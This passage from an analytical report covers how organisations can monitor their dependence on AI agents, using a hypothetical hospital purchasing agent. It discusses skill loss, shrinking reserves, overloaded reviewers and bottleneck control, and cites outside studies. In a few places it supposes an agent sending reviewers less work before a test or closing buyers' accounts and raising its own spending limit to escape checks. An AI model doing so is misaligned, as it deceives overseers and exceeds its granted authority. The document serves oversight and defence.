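- find out what is in stock without the agent's records;
- decide which orders can't wait;
- judge which substitutes are clinically acceptable;
- reach suppliers through accounts that still work, with the authority to spend;
- work out afterwards what the agent had already ordered, so that nothing arrives twice.

Staff don't have to stay good at getting the best price on gloves. The most important skill for them to keep is noticing a failure, because they need it while the system is running. It's obvious when a purchasing agent goes offline, but one that has started ordering the wrong ventilator valve still appears to work. Switching the agent off would not test this skill, so the group could plant a few wrong orders, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching a supplier, and count how many the staff catch.

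### When withdrawing the system would do harm

The more useful a system is, the more people lose when it is taken away. At the rates above, one unaided day a month would leave 240 orders unplaced until the agent came back. That is tolerable for printer paper but may not be in medicine. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that is right, then in every 100 colonoscopies done without AI, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight patients that they would have found with it.

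This counts more strongly against a test when the benefit of AI is well established. The Polish doctors could work without AI on some days because both methods were part of routine care. Pedersen and colleagues found no benefit for experienced doctors, so withdrawing the software from them may do patients little harm. But if AI becomes the expected standard, an ethics board would have more reason to refuse a test, and researchers may lose the chance to measure unaided skill just as reliance on the software becomes widespread. Participants may also object, like the developers who declined METR's experiment because they did not want to work without AI.

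Less disruptive tests can answer part of the question. Doctors could look for growths in recorded colonoscopies, with no patient at risk. Before seeing the agent's choice, buyers could write down the order they would place, and the agent could then buy as usual. Neither test recreates a real failure, when staff are under pressure and the stock figures may be wrong, so good results would leave some doubt. Bad results would be more informative, since staff who can't choose a supplier under calm conditions are unlikely to manage it in an emergency.

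Even a brief withdrawal of access to a chatbot would be hard to justify for some users. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who asked Claude for permission to make basic decisions, including ones about money and physical safety. Cutting them off to see how they cope could hurt the people who depend on it most. Researchers could instead ask willing users to try one decision alone, with help still available, and compare how they manage after a month and after a year.

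## Is slack being used up?

If the agent fails, staff who can still buy by hand will need a few days to catch up, and the hospitals will need enough stock to last until then. Suppose the group had 30 days' supply of sterile gloves when the agent took over and has 8 days' supply 24 months later. Surgeons haven't noticed a change, because they have had gloves for every operation. Then a flood closes the supplier's warehouse for 10 days. The hospitals would have had 20 days' supply left with the original stock, but now they run out after 8 days and can't operate for the last two.

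The service was equally good throughout the 24 months while the hospitals' protection shrank, so a monitor has to measure the reserve directly.

### A cushion or a waste of money

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) introduced the idea of slack to organisation theory. They saw a firm as a coalition of people who depend on each other but want different things. As Friedberg explains in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, they used "organizational slack" for the partly hidden reserves that let those people escape the constraints management imposes on them. A department head with a padded budget has slack in this sense, as does a hospital with a full storeroom.

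In 1981, Bourgeois defined slack more favourably, as a "cushion of potential resources" that lets an organisation adapt to pressure and change its strategy (quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Organizational Slack or Goldilocks and the Three Budgets*). In *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981), he observed that writers usually discussed slack without trying to measure it, and he proposed a measure based on financial data. Financial data are easy to get, but they don't show whether gloves are the right size or whether a reviewer has a free hour.

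A reserve costs the same whether it protects patients or only makes a manager's life easier, so it is an obvious target for savings. In *Slack in public administration*, Busch (2002) notes that many techniques of the "new public management" are meant to reduce slack, and concludes that researchers need to work out how to measure changes in it.

### Why cutting measured costs removes reserves

Suppose each day's supply of gloves costs $2,000 a year to store. Cutting the stock from 30 days to 8 saves $44,000 a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance of a 10-day interruption, and that each day without gloves costs $600,000 in cancelled operations. With 8 days of stock, the interruption would leave two days without gloves. Those days would cost $1.2 million, or $60,000 a year on average, so the cut loses more than it saves.

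The accounts will probably show the opposite. The chance of getting through 24 months without an interruption is 0.95², or about 90%. In that case, the group would see only the saving, and the agent would look like a better buyer than the staff it replaced.

Most of the cut was harmless in this example. Reducing stock from 30 days to 10 saves $40,000 a year and still covers a 10-day interruption. The further reduction to 8 days saves another $4,000 and accounts for the whole expected loss. An agent could find the right level if it knew the chance, length and cost of interruptions, but a purchasing record contains storage costs for every month and, in most cases, no interruptions.

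*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a similar process among people. It argues that any job leaves workers some freedom in how they do it. Workers try to save effort, while managers press them to save money, and both pressures push the work towards the limit of what is safe. Extra layers of protection don't reliably stop this, because breaching one of several defences has no immediate visible effect. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, people in different parts of a shipping company had each been trying to save money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

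Rasmussen drew on inquiries into accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so his cases can't show how often organisations under the same pressure stop in time. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulated his account on a computer and reproduced the drift. This shows that his assumptions are enough to produce it, but real organisations may not meet them. Applying the idea to AI agents requires a further inference. A purchasing agent doesn't get tired, so it may lack the pull towards less effort, but its instructions often include pressure on costs.

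Rasmussen was also sceptical of just adding a bigger margin, because people tend to adapt until they have used it up. The hospital group's equivalent would be a rule that the agent must keep at least 10 days' supply of gloves. An agent that minimises cost would then hold exactly 10, and one late delivery would take the stock below the minimum. The group would do better to also set a normal level of, say, 20 days and record each time the stock falls between the two. Rasmussen preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise working near it.

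*Aligned AI Needs Slack*, a 2022 forum post, applies the word "slack" to an AI system's goals. It argues that a system that maximises one precisely defined quantity has no slack, and that a safe system needs room to accept many outcomes as good enough. The post contains no model or experiment, and its author labelled it "Half-baked". One commenter replied that a system indifferent between many outcomes still has to pick one, and nothing ensures it picks a good one. Another said the post was really about low-impact AI, since people with plenty of slack can be very ambitious.

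The first objection applies to purchasing too. If the group tells the agent only to keep spending under a ceiling, the agent has no reason to cut the glove stock once spending is below that ceiling, but it has no reason to keep the stock either. A looser spending goal doesn't guarantee spare gloves, so the group still has to count the boxes in the storeroom.

### What to measure

The hospital group could track five indicators. The first three are ordinary business measures, and the other two matter more as an agent works faster.

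| Indicator | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Days of stock | usable stock ÷ daily use | 4,000 boxes ÷ 500 a day = 8 days |
| Spare capacity | most a backup supplier can deliver − what it already delivers | 600 − 540 = 60 boxes a day |
| Cash reserve | available cash ÷ daily spending that can't wait | $3 million ÷ $100,000 = 30 days |
| Time before an error becomes irreversible | time until an order can't be cancelled − time until someone notices the error | 4 hours − 3 hours = 1 hour |
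| Unused reviewer time | checks that staff can do − checks that arrive | 50 − 48 = 2 checks a day |

Eight days of stock leaves one day to spare if a delivery takes seven. A backup supplier with 60 spare boxes a day could supply only 12% of what the hospitals use.

The fourth indicator can worsen even if the people who do the checking work exactly as before. If suppliers start shipping two hours after an order instead of four, staff who notice errors after three hours will always be too late, even though a log would show that they checked every order. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed how an AI company might oversee coding agents on its own systems. They found the same weakness, that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid control useless. They studied a generic company reconstructed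 from public documents, so their analysis shows how controls could fail but not how often they do.

### When reviewers have no time to spare

Suppose one member of staff checks the agent's unusual orders and can do 50 checks a day. A standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time between an order's arrival and the end of its check:

average time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

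| Orders arriving per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time in system |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0.05 day |
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 day |
| 45 | 90% | 0.2 day |
| 48 | 96% | 0.5 day |
| 49 | 98% | 1 day |

With an eight-hour working day, the average delay is 24 minutes at 30 orders a day and four hours at 48. A 60% increase in work therefore makes the delay ten times as long. At 50 orders a day, the queue would on average keep growing.

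The formula assumes that orders arrive at random at a steady average rate, that check times also vary at random, with many short checks and a few long ones, and that nobody abandons the queue. It gives the long-run average delay. At 48 orders a day, starting from an empty queue, the delay would take a couple of months to get close to half a day, so a trial in the first week would underestimate the long-run delay. If every check took exactly the same time, the delay at 48 orders a day would be 0.26 day, more than seven times the delay at 30. But an agent may send many orders at once, for example when a supplier changes its prices, which would lengthen the delays.

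Spare time also determines how quickly the reviewer recovers from a shock. If a product recall adds 100 checks in one morning, a reviewer who normally gets 30 orders a day has time for 20 extra and clears the backlog in 5 days. One who normally gets 48 has time for only 2 extra and needs 50 days.

All of this assumes the reviewer keeps checking with the same care. A busy reviewer might start skimming and do 80 checks a day. With 48 arrivals, the formula gives an average delay of 15 minutes, down from the original 24. A monitor who measured only delay would conclude the reviewer had more slack than before.

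### A company where AI wrote most of the code

Something close to this happened at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

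The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human review that included a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

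If these percentages apply to the same months as the growth in volume, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests at the end as at the start, while the number that went through without human review grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 89 had a human review and 11 didn't. By the end there were 310, of which about 211 had a human review and 99 didn't.

Delays across the company followed the same pattern as the skimming reviewer. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of pull requests were finished. It rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell because more changes bypassed the queue for human comment. The bottleneck remained for pull requests that got a written human comment. Their figure rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114 and was still about 73 in 2026.

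The study did not find that the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and the share the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Relative to their other work, developers were no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-written more often.

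Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, in which case the company was right to cut it. Or it may have been a reserve against an unusual fault that hasn't occurred yet. The data fit both explanations. The company could learn more by planting harmless faults in a sample of changes and comparing how many get past human reviewers with how many get past automated ones.

This is also a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on AI spending, so its volume probably grew more than most companies' would. Evidence from other projects points the same way but is less consistent. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said that more pull requests have needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Respondents also described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a source of pressure. *On Autopilot?* (2026)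 found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

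Reviewers are responding by using AI themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), all but 1% of the developers surveyed had some experience of AI review, and a quarter used AI to decide which changes needed their attention. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of changes may have led people to use AI review, though the survey's correlations can't establish that. Maintainers could also protect their time by refusing submissions from strangers, but they would lose useful ones too.

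### Agents that draw on the same reserve

Several agents can also run down a reserve they share, as the four hospitals' purchasing agents did. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test how language models manage shared resources. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then discuss the results, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

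Together, the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. If they catch 60, which is 20% too much, the lake has 80 tons the next month and 40 the month after. They would seem to be succeeding for the first two months, but in the third they couldn't catch 60 tons even by emptying the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this and two similar problems. GPT-4o did best, with its groups sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Most models never did. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%, and asking them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes that prompt, which also included how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from knowing that amount.

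These models are now old, but newer ones have also failed when resources are scarce. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of one model a shared store of electricity. They told each copy to keep its own power supply going and warned it that heavy use of the store could reduce everyone's future supply. The copies couldn't communicate. Together they needed 11 kWh a night from the store, which refilled fastest when half full. The researchers changed only the speed of refilling, and repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

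All three models kept the store at a healthy level, apart from a few small dips, as long as their needs didn't exceed the store's maximum refill rate. When their needs were 1.2 times that rate, 29 of 30 runs ended with the store practically empty. The store could replace at most 9.17 kWh a day, so the agents were short by about 1.8 kWh, less than 5% of their 40 kWh total night-time demand. A calculation with the same rules showed that a planner acting for the whole group could have preserved the store. Even purely selfish users would have preserved it if they cared enough about later rounds.

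Raising the models' reasoning effort didn't reliably help. Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level dropped from 45.5% to 10.2%, but the other two models did no better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say they can't tell from the experiment whether the agents planned badly, misunderstood how the store refilled or failed to coordinate. The groups were also small and identical, and two of the three models were lightweight versions.

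Watching the store would have revealed the problem much earlier than watching for power shortages. The store fell below half full between rounds 5 and 7, but 93% to 99% of the electricity that agents had to buy from outside came in the last 12 of the 24 rounds. The ratio of use to refilling gave an even earlier warning, because it was above 1 from the start. A hospital group can calculate the same ratio for its supplies. If it uses 550 boxes of gloves a day and receives 500, the ratio is 1.1, and a stock of 4,000 boxes will run out in 80 days.

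Letting agents make their own rules may not stop them from draining a shared reserve. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a fishery could write rules as short programs and vote on them. They wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those rules down. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues that electing a leader can improve how such groups deliberate. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites work in which agents did better when they explicitly considered future consequences. These are all simulations, so they show that agents can drain a shared reserve, but not that agents in real organisations are doing so.

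### Finding out whether a reserve is enough

More slack isn't always better. In *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments*, Bradley (2010) describes earlier research as divided between the view that slack hurts performance by letting inefficiency persist and the view that it helps by supporting experiments and absorbing shocks. The evidence is mixed, and researchers have partly reconciled it with a curve in which the effect of extra slack depends on how much an organisation already has. A hospital can't work out from this curve how many gloves to keep, because the answer depends on rare events.

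Past records are a weak guide to those events. If a long interruption has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is 36%. Twenty years without one would be surprising only if the risk were above about 14% a year. At the costs in the glove example, the last two days of stock are worth $60,000 a year if the risk is 5%, and $168,000 if it is 14%. Storing them costs $4,000, so the group should keep them in either case. It doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk to decide that, but it might for the twentieth day of stock.

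Slack can also move elsewhere, so measuring it in only one place is misleading. The supplier might agree to hold the 22 days of gloves that the agent removed. The total would be the same, but those gloves would be no use if the flood hit the supplier's warehouse. If the supplier has promised the same boxes to two other hospital groups, the total is smaller than each group thinks. The slack may also come out of people's working time. Suppose 30 nurses each spend 10 minutes a day looking for gloves because the storeroom is often nearly empty. At $40 an hour, that costs $73,000 a year, more than the $44,000 that the agent saved. The purchasing accounts show only the saving, because the nurses' time is part of the wards' payroll.

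A stress test is the main way to learn whether a reserve would work. The group can start on paper by choosing a shock, such as a 10-day interruption, and calculating what would run out first. Someone should then inspect the stock. The records may show 4,000 boxes of gloves, which is 8 days' supply at the usual 500 boxes a day. If 1,000 of them have expired or are in sizes that few surgeons wear, and an emergency raises use to 600 boxes a day, the remaining 3,000 will last 5 days. A drill can test other parts of the reserve, for example by asking one hospital to send gloves to another at short notice, or by trying to draw on a credit line that the group counts as cash.

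The group can extend its earlier test, which used planted wrong orders, by sending its reviewers 100 extra orders in one morning. It should measure how long they take to catch up and how many errors they find, because reviewers who catch up in a day by skimming haven't shown that they have slack. It should also not tell the agent the date of the test, because the agent might then send the reviewers less work beforehand.

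A test uses up some of the reserve, so the group shouldn't run one when stocks are already low. It also covers only the shock that someone thought of. A flood that stops glove deliveries may also keep reviewers at home, and testing for each shortage separately won't show how the hospitals would cope with both at once.

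## Does the system control a bottleneck?

A full storeroom gives a hospital time to get supplies some other way, which helps only if another way exists. Suppose every order the group places now goes through the purchasing agent. We then know that the agent is busy, but not how much control it has.

If staff could phone the same suppliers within the hour, a failure of the agent would delay the group by an hour. But if the agent's vendor holds the only working logins to the suppliers' ordering systems, the group might need weeks to replace the agent, and the vendor could use that to raise its price. The agent may also have the authority to refuse a ward's request, or to buy a different product from the one the ward wanted, and its choice stands unless someone reverses it.

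Handling a lot of traffic gives a party no control unless it is also hard to replace or has authority. A party can have either one without the other. A hospital's internet cable may be impossible to replace for a day, which gives its owner some power over the hospital, but the cable can't block a particular order for gloves. A clerk may have the authority to refuse the order, but if a colleague can also approve it, the ward can ask the colleague instead. Control is greatest when a party can refuse a request and nobody else can grant it.

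Some bottlenecks are deliberate. A hospital may want every dose of morphine to go through a pharmacist, so finding a bottleneck is a reason to ask who chose it and why.

### Traffic and connections

An ordering system can be drawn as six points joined by seven lines. Two wards, North and South, each have a line to the agent, and the agent has a line to a supplier. There is also a manual route, in which either ward can phone a buyer, the buyer can ask the finance office to approve an order, and the finance office can place it with the supplier.

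Betweenness, a common network measure, counts how often a point lies on the shortest route between two others. If two routes tie, each counts as half. The agent lies on the shortest routes from North and South to the supplier and ties with the buyer as the link between the two wards, so its betweenness is 2.5 out of a possible 10. The buyer also scores 2.5, because the buyer links both wards to the finance office. The measure ranks them equally, although every order goes through the agent and none goes through the buyer.

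Another test is to remove a point and see whether the rest of the network stays connected. Without the agent, orders can still reach the supplier by the manual route. But if the finance office's account with the supplier lapses after a year without use, its line to the supplier disappears, and removing the agent cuts the supplier off from everyone else. The agent has then become a cut node, a point whose removal splits the network.

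The order log would look the same before and after the account lapsed, because the agent placed every order in both periods. The agent's betweenness would rise from 2.5 to 4.5, but so would the buyer's. If the monitor counted only the routes from wards to the supplier, the agent would have the maximum score throughout, because betweenness ignores a longer backup route. Removing the agent from the drawing is the better test for this purpose, but it still treats any remaining connection as good enough, even one through a buyer who can handle only a fraction of the orders.

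### Whether the others have enough capacity

Electricity markets have a test that takes capacity into account. California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), written by the market monitors at the company that runs most of the state's grid, calls a supplier pivotal if the remaining suppliers can't meet demand without it. The monitors calculate a residual supply index:

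residual supply index = (total capacity − the party's capacity) / demand

A value below 1 means the party is pivotal. Suppose carriers in the hospitals' region can deliver 120 loads of medical supplies a day, and the hospitals need 100. If an agent controls 15 of those loads, the index is (120 − 15)/100 = 1.05, and the other carriers can meet the need without it. If it controls 30, the index is 0.90. The agent is then pivotal with only a quarter of the capacity, because it controls more than the region's 20 spare loads.

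The same calculation works for the group's own ability to place orders. Without the agent, staff can place 60 orders a day. The group usually places 300, so the index is 0.2 and the agent is pivotal. For the 50 orders that can't wait until the next day, the index is 1.2, so the agent isn't pivotal.

Because the index depends on demand, a party may be pivotal for only a few hours a year. California's monitors calculate it for each hour of the day-ahead market, first without the largest supplier, then without the largest two, and then without the largest three.

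| Hours with an index below 1 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the largest supplier | 44 | 26 | 24 | 0 |
| Without the largest two | 79 | 75 | 97 | 7 |
| Without the largest three | 130 | 129 | 176 | 23 |

Even the 176 hours in 2024 were only 2% of the year, so they would barely affect an annual average. The number dropped in 2025 partly because of new batteries and partly because demand was lower. In the real-time market, which covers much of the western United States, most of the intervals with an index below 1 were between 6 and 9 in the evening. A hospital group should likewise calculate the index for its worst weeks. If a flu outbreak raises the need from 100 loads to 110, an agent with 15 loads becomes pivotal, because the others can supply only 105 and the index falls to 105/110, or 0.95.

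The monitors remove two or three suppliers together because a few large suppliers may bid in ways that push prices up. Electricity users barely cut back when prices rise, and new power stations take years to build. Purchasing agents might act together simply because they run on the same model. If three agents each control 15 loads, the index is 1.05 with one of them removed, 0.90 with two removed and 0.75 with all three removed.

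The real-time version of the test also recognizes that a large supplier can't always withhold all its supply. It counts the least that the three largest suppliers could supply and the most that everyone else could. If 12 of the agent's 30 loads are under contracts that it can't cancel, it can withhold only 18. The index is then 1.02, and the agent isn't pivotal.

The calculation can also go wrong if it treats different kinds of load as interchangeable. Suppose 20 of the 100 loads must travel in refrigerated trucks, the region has 25 such trucks, and the agent's 15 loads are all refrigerated. The overall index is still 1.05, but for refrigerated loads it is (25 − 15)/20 = 0.5.

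A supplier can be pivotal without exploiting its position, so California ISO examines suppliers' behaviour separately, by comparing actual prices with an estimate of what they would be if everyone bid near cost. In the day-ahead market, this markup rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, although pivotal suppliers were present in fewer hours. California ISO attributes the rise largely to how its simulation treats the cost of starting up gas plants, and still judges the market competitive. A hospital group that finds its agent is pivotal would similarly have to examine how the agent used that position before accusing it or its vendor of wrongdoing.

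### How financial regulators judge who is replaceable

Bank regulators have worked on this problem for longer than anyone monitoring AI. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, scores large banks in five equally weighted categories, one of which is substitutability. The substitutability score is based on a bank's share of four activities. Holding securities for clients and processing payments count for a third each, while trading and underwriting new shares and bonds count for a sixth each. Scores are in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

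Suppose a bank holds 12% of the securities, processes 9% of the payments, and has 3% of both underwriting and trading. Its substitutability score is

1,200/3 + 900/3 + 300/6 + 300/6 = 800 basis points

The Committee caps this score at 500, because it found in 2013 that the category had a greater effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, so substitutability can add at most 100 points, and a bank qualifies as systemically important only above 130. A bank that was the sole provider of all four services would therefore not qualify on that ground alone, unless supervisors used their judgement to add it. The Committee has said it wants to look at alternative methods so that it can remove the cap.

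A market share also doesn't show whether competitors have room for a failed bank's clients. In the delivery example, an agent with a quarter of the region's 120-load capacity was pivotal. If the region could deliver 140 loads and the agent controlled 35, its share would still be a quarter, but it would not be pivotal because the others could deliver 105. The Basel method has the advantage that outsiders can check it, because the Basel Committee (2025) published the totals as well as each bank's figures for its 2025 assessment.

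The European Union applies a similar idea to technology companies. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms keep registers of their contracts for computing and communications services. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisors used these registers to assess how important each provider was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 providers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to the law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

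Pooling the registers can reveal a dependence that no single firm would see, such as forty banks all relying on one data centre. Designating the provider lets the supervisors directly oversee how it manages its risks, but it doesn't give the banks an alternative provider.

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests how authorities could measure dependence on AI services. To judge how easily a service can be replaced, the Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggests looking at the cost and time of switching, the number of competing providers, the relative price and performance of widely used AI services, and how many firms use systems in which one company supplies several layers, such as the model and the cloud it runs on. To judge how critical a service is,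 authorities could keep registers of critical AI services and count the systemically important firms whose critical operations depend on them.

Most of these data don't exist yet. The Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. They had no agreed definitions, so if two banks modified the same outside model, one might report it as "third-party" and the other as "internally developed". Surveys mostly relied on banks to say how critical a service was and generally left out the AI companies. The Board found little evidence that authorities were evaluating in depth whether firms could replace their AI services.

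Authorities mostly have evidence of concentration. In a survey of UK financial firms cited by the Financial Stability Board, the top three AI model providers made up 44% of those that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. We can't tell from this whether a bank could move from one of the three to another in a day or would need a year. The hospital group has one advantage over these regulators, since it can ask each supplier how long a switch would take and then try it.

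### The Amazon outage of October 2025

An organisation can also have a bottleneck that its diagrams don't show. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one whose failure disrupted a large cloud region in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. The fault was in automation that manages DNS, the internet's address book, for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. AWS does not describe the automation as AI.

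One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a plan listing the machines that should answer requests to DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans, each in a separate zone so that the others could carry on if one failed. Just before the outage, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had finished applying a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster Enactor, which was now clearing out old plans, then deleted the old plan and left the address empty. None of the Enactors could repair the address, so engineers had to do it by hand.

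Restoring the addresses took a little over two and a half hours, but customers could not reliably start new virtual servers until 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the outage began. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB came back, that system had so many connections to renew that they expired before it could finish, and AWS had no established procedure for getting it working again.

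The outage also exposed dependencies that few customers could have known about. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, could not run queries with one common type of login anywhere in the world, because Redshift looked up their user groups through a service in Virginia. Amazon's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a system that held account data gave it invalid answers, which locked out legitimate customers. Engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery. Outside Amazon, the messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to *AWS Outage*, a report by the German technology news site Heise.

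Virtual servers that were already running stayed up. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, although updates between them and Virginia lagged.

The three Enactors would probably have passed the removal test, because if any one failed, the other two could do the work. The trouble came from an Enactor that kept running with out-of-date information and from a record that all three could change. A monitor therefore also has to check what supposedly separate routes share. In the hospital group's network, the buyer and the agent might both sign in through the same login service. That service isn't one of the six points drawn, but if it fails, both routes to the supplier fail.

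AWS turned off this automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. AWS was frank about the causes in its account, but Amazon has a reputation to protect, and AWS did not report how many customers were affected.

### Authority over decisions

Even if the group could replace the agent within a day, the agent might still decide most of what the hospitals buy until then. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a way to compare how much various people and systems decide:

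control mass = rate × impact × reach × φ

Rate is how many decisions the party makes in a given time, impact is their average size, and reach is the number of places where each one takes effect. The last term, φ, is the share of those decisions that the party can put into effect without anyone substantively reversing them.

Suppose the agent places 300 orders a day, worth $400 on average. Each order affects one hospital, and 99% of them stand, so the agent's control mass is 118,800. The purchasing director makes four decisions a day worth $20,000 each, all of which stand, for a control mass of 80,000. On this measure the agent has more control, even if the director can switch it off. Multiplying the terms also means that thousands of glove orders can outweigh one decision to close an operating theatre, unless somebody assigns that decision a large enough impact. The paper has no scale for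 doing so.

For Shu and Wei, the largest number isn't enough to show that control has passed to an AI system. The system must also have some authority over irreversible decisions, over critical resources such as money or privileged logins, or over the growth of its own powers. They argue that people keep control if the system has no authority over irreversible decisions, can't directly use critical resources, and can expand its powers only slowly unless outsiders approve. Their proof of this is weaker than it looks, because a limit on how fast powers grow doesn't limit how large they eventually become. The advice to keep these kinds of authority apart could still be sound.

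The paper's suggested measures for software operations are easier to use. One is the share of actions that AI tools start when deploying software, repairing faults or managing credentials. Another is how often people override those actions. The paper is theoretical and states that researchers still have to calibrate it sector by sector, so the hospital group can't use it to determine what share would be too high.

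The group might place 6,000 orders in a month. If the agent starts 5,700 of them, its share is 95%. That share can overstate the agent's control, because the agent may only be filling requests from the wards. It can also understate it, because a buyer may start an order but choose from a list with only one option, prepared by the agent.

The group should count changes to access separately, because a few of them can matter more than thousands of orders. These changes include approving a supplier, closing a buyer's account and raising a spending limit. Suppose the agent started 15 of the 20 made that month. An agent that can close buyers' accounts can remove the manual route by itself, and one that can raise its own spending limit can avoid the checks that apply above that limit.

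The group should list every person and program that can grant or revoke access, and practise revoking the agent's access without its help. If only the vendor can revoke it and takes three days to do so, the agent keeps its access for three days after the group decides to end it.

### What a low reversal rate means

Suppose staff review the agent's 5,700 orders and reverse 57 of them, or 1%. The agent may be making very few mistakes, or staff may be approving almost everything without much thought. If staff reverse only orders that are wrong, then

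reversal rate = error rate × share of errors caught

A low product can therefore come from either factor:

| | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Orders reversed | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good decisions, careful review | 1.1% | 90% | 57 | 6 |
| Poor decisions, nominal review | 10% | 10% | 57 | 513 |

Both rows have the same record of reversals. Shu and Wei warn that a person in the loop doesn't keep people in control if that person only approves what the machine proposes, under time pressure or without a good view of the facts.

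The group can tell the two cases apart using seeded errors, the wrong orders planted in the earlier test of whether staff notice a failure. Suppose the group plants 50. If the reviewers catch 45, or 90%, dividing the 1% reversal rate by 0.9 gives an estimated error rate of about 1.1%. If they catch only 5, or 10%, the estimate is 10%.

With a sample of only 50, catching 5 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 4% to 21%, which puts the agent's error rate between roughly 5% and 23%. That range is too wide for judging the agent, but even a 21% catch rate would mean the review isn't working.

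The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones. Anyone would notice an order for a million gloves, so testing with such orders would make the reviewers look better than they are. The group could copy mistakes that it discovered late, such as an order for a valve that fits an older ventilator. It should plant only a few at a time, since reviewers who keep finding errors will become more alert. It should also check a sample of the real orders that staff reversed. If 20 of the 57 were correct after all, staff caught only 37 real errors, and the estimated error rate in the first row falls from 1.1% to about 0.7%.

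Seeding errors won't expose a bias that is invisible in any single order, such as a steady preference for one supplier among several acceptable ones. The earlier exercise in which managers chose a supplier before seeing the agent's recommendation is a better test for this kind of bias.

Reviewers may also spot an error and approve the order anyway, because reversing it needs a signature they can't get or because no other supplier can deliver in time. The group should ask them to record each error they notice, even when they approve the order. If they notice 45 of the 50 planted errors but reverse only 5 of those orders, giving them more time to check won't help. They need the authority to refuse an order and another supplier to buy from.

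## Is a tipping point near?

A hospital group that finds its staff losing practice can often fix the problem by going back to its earlier arrangements, but after a tipping point that is no longer enough.

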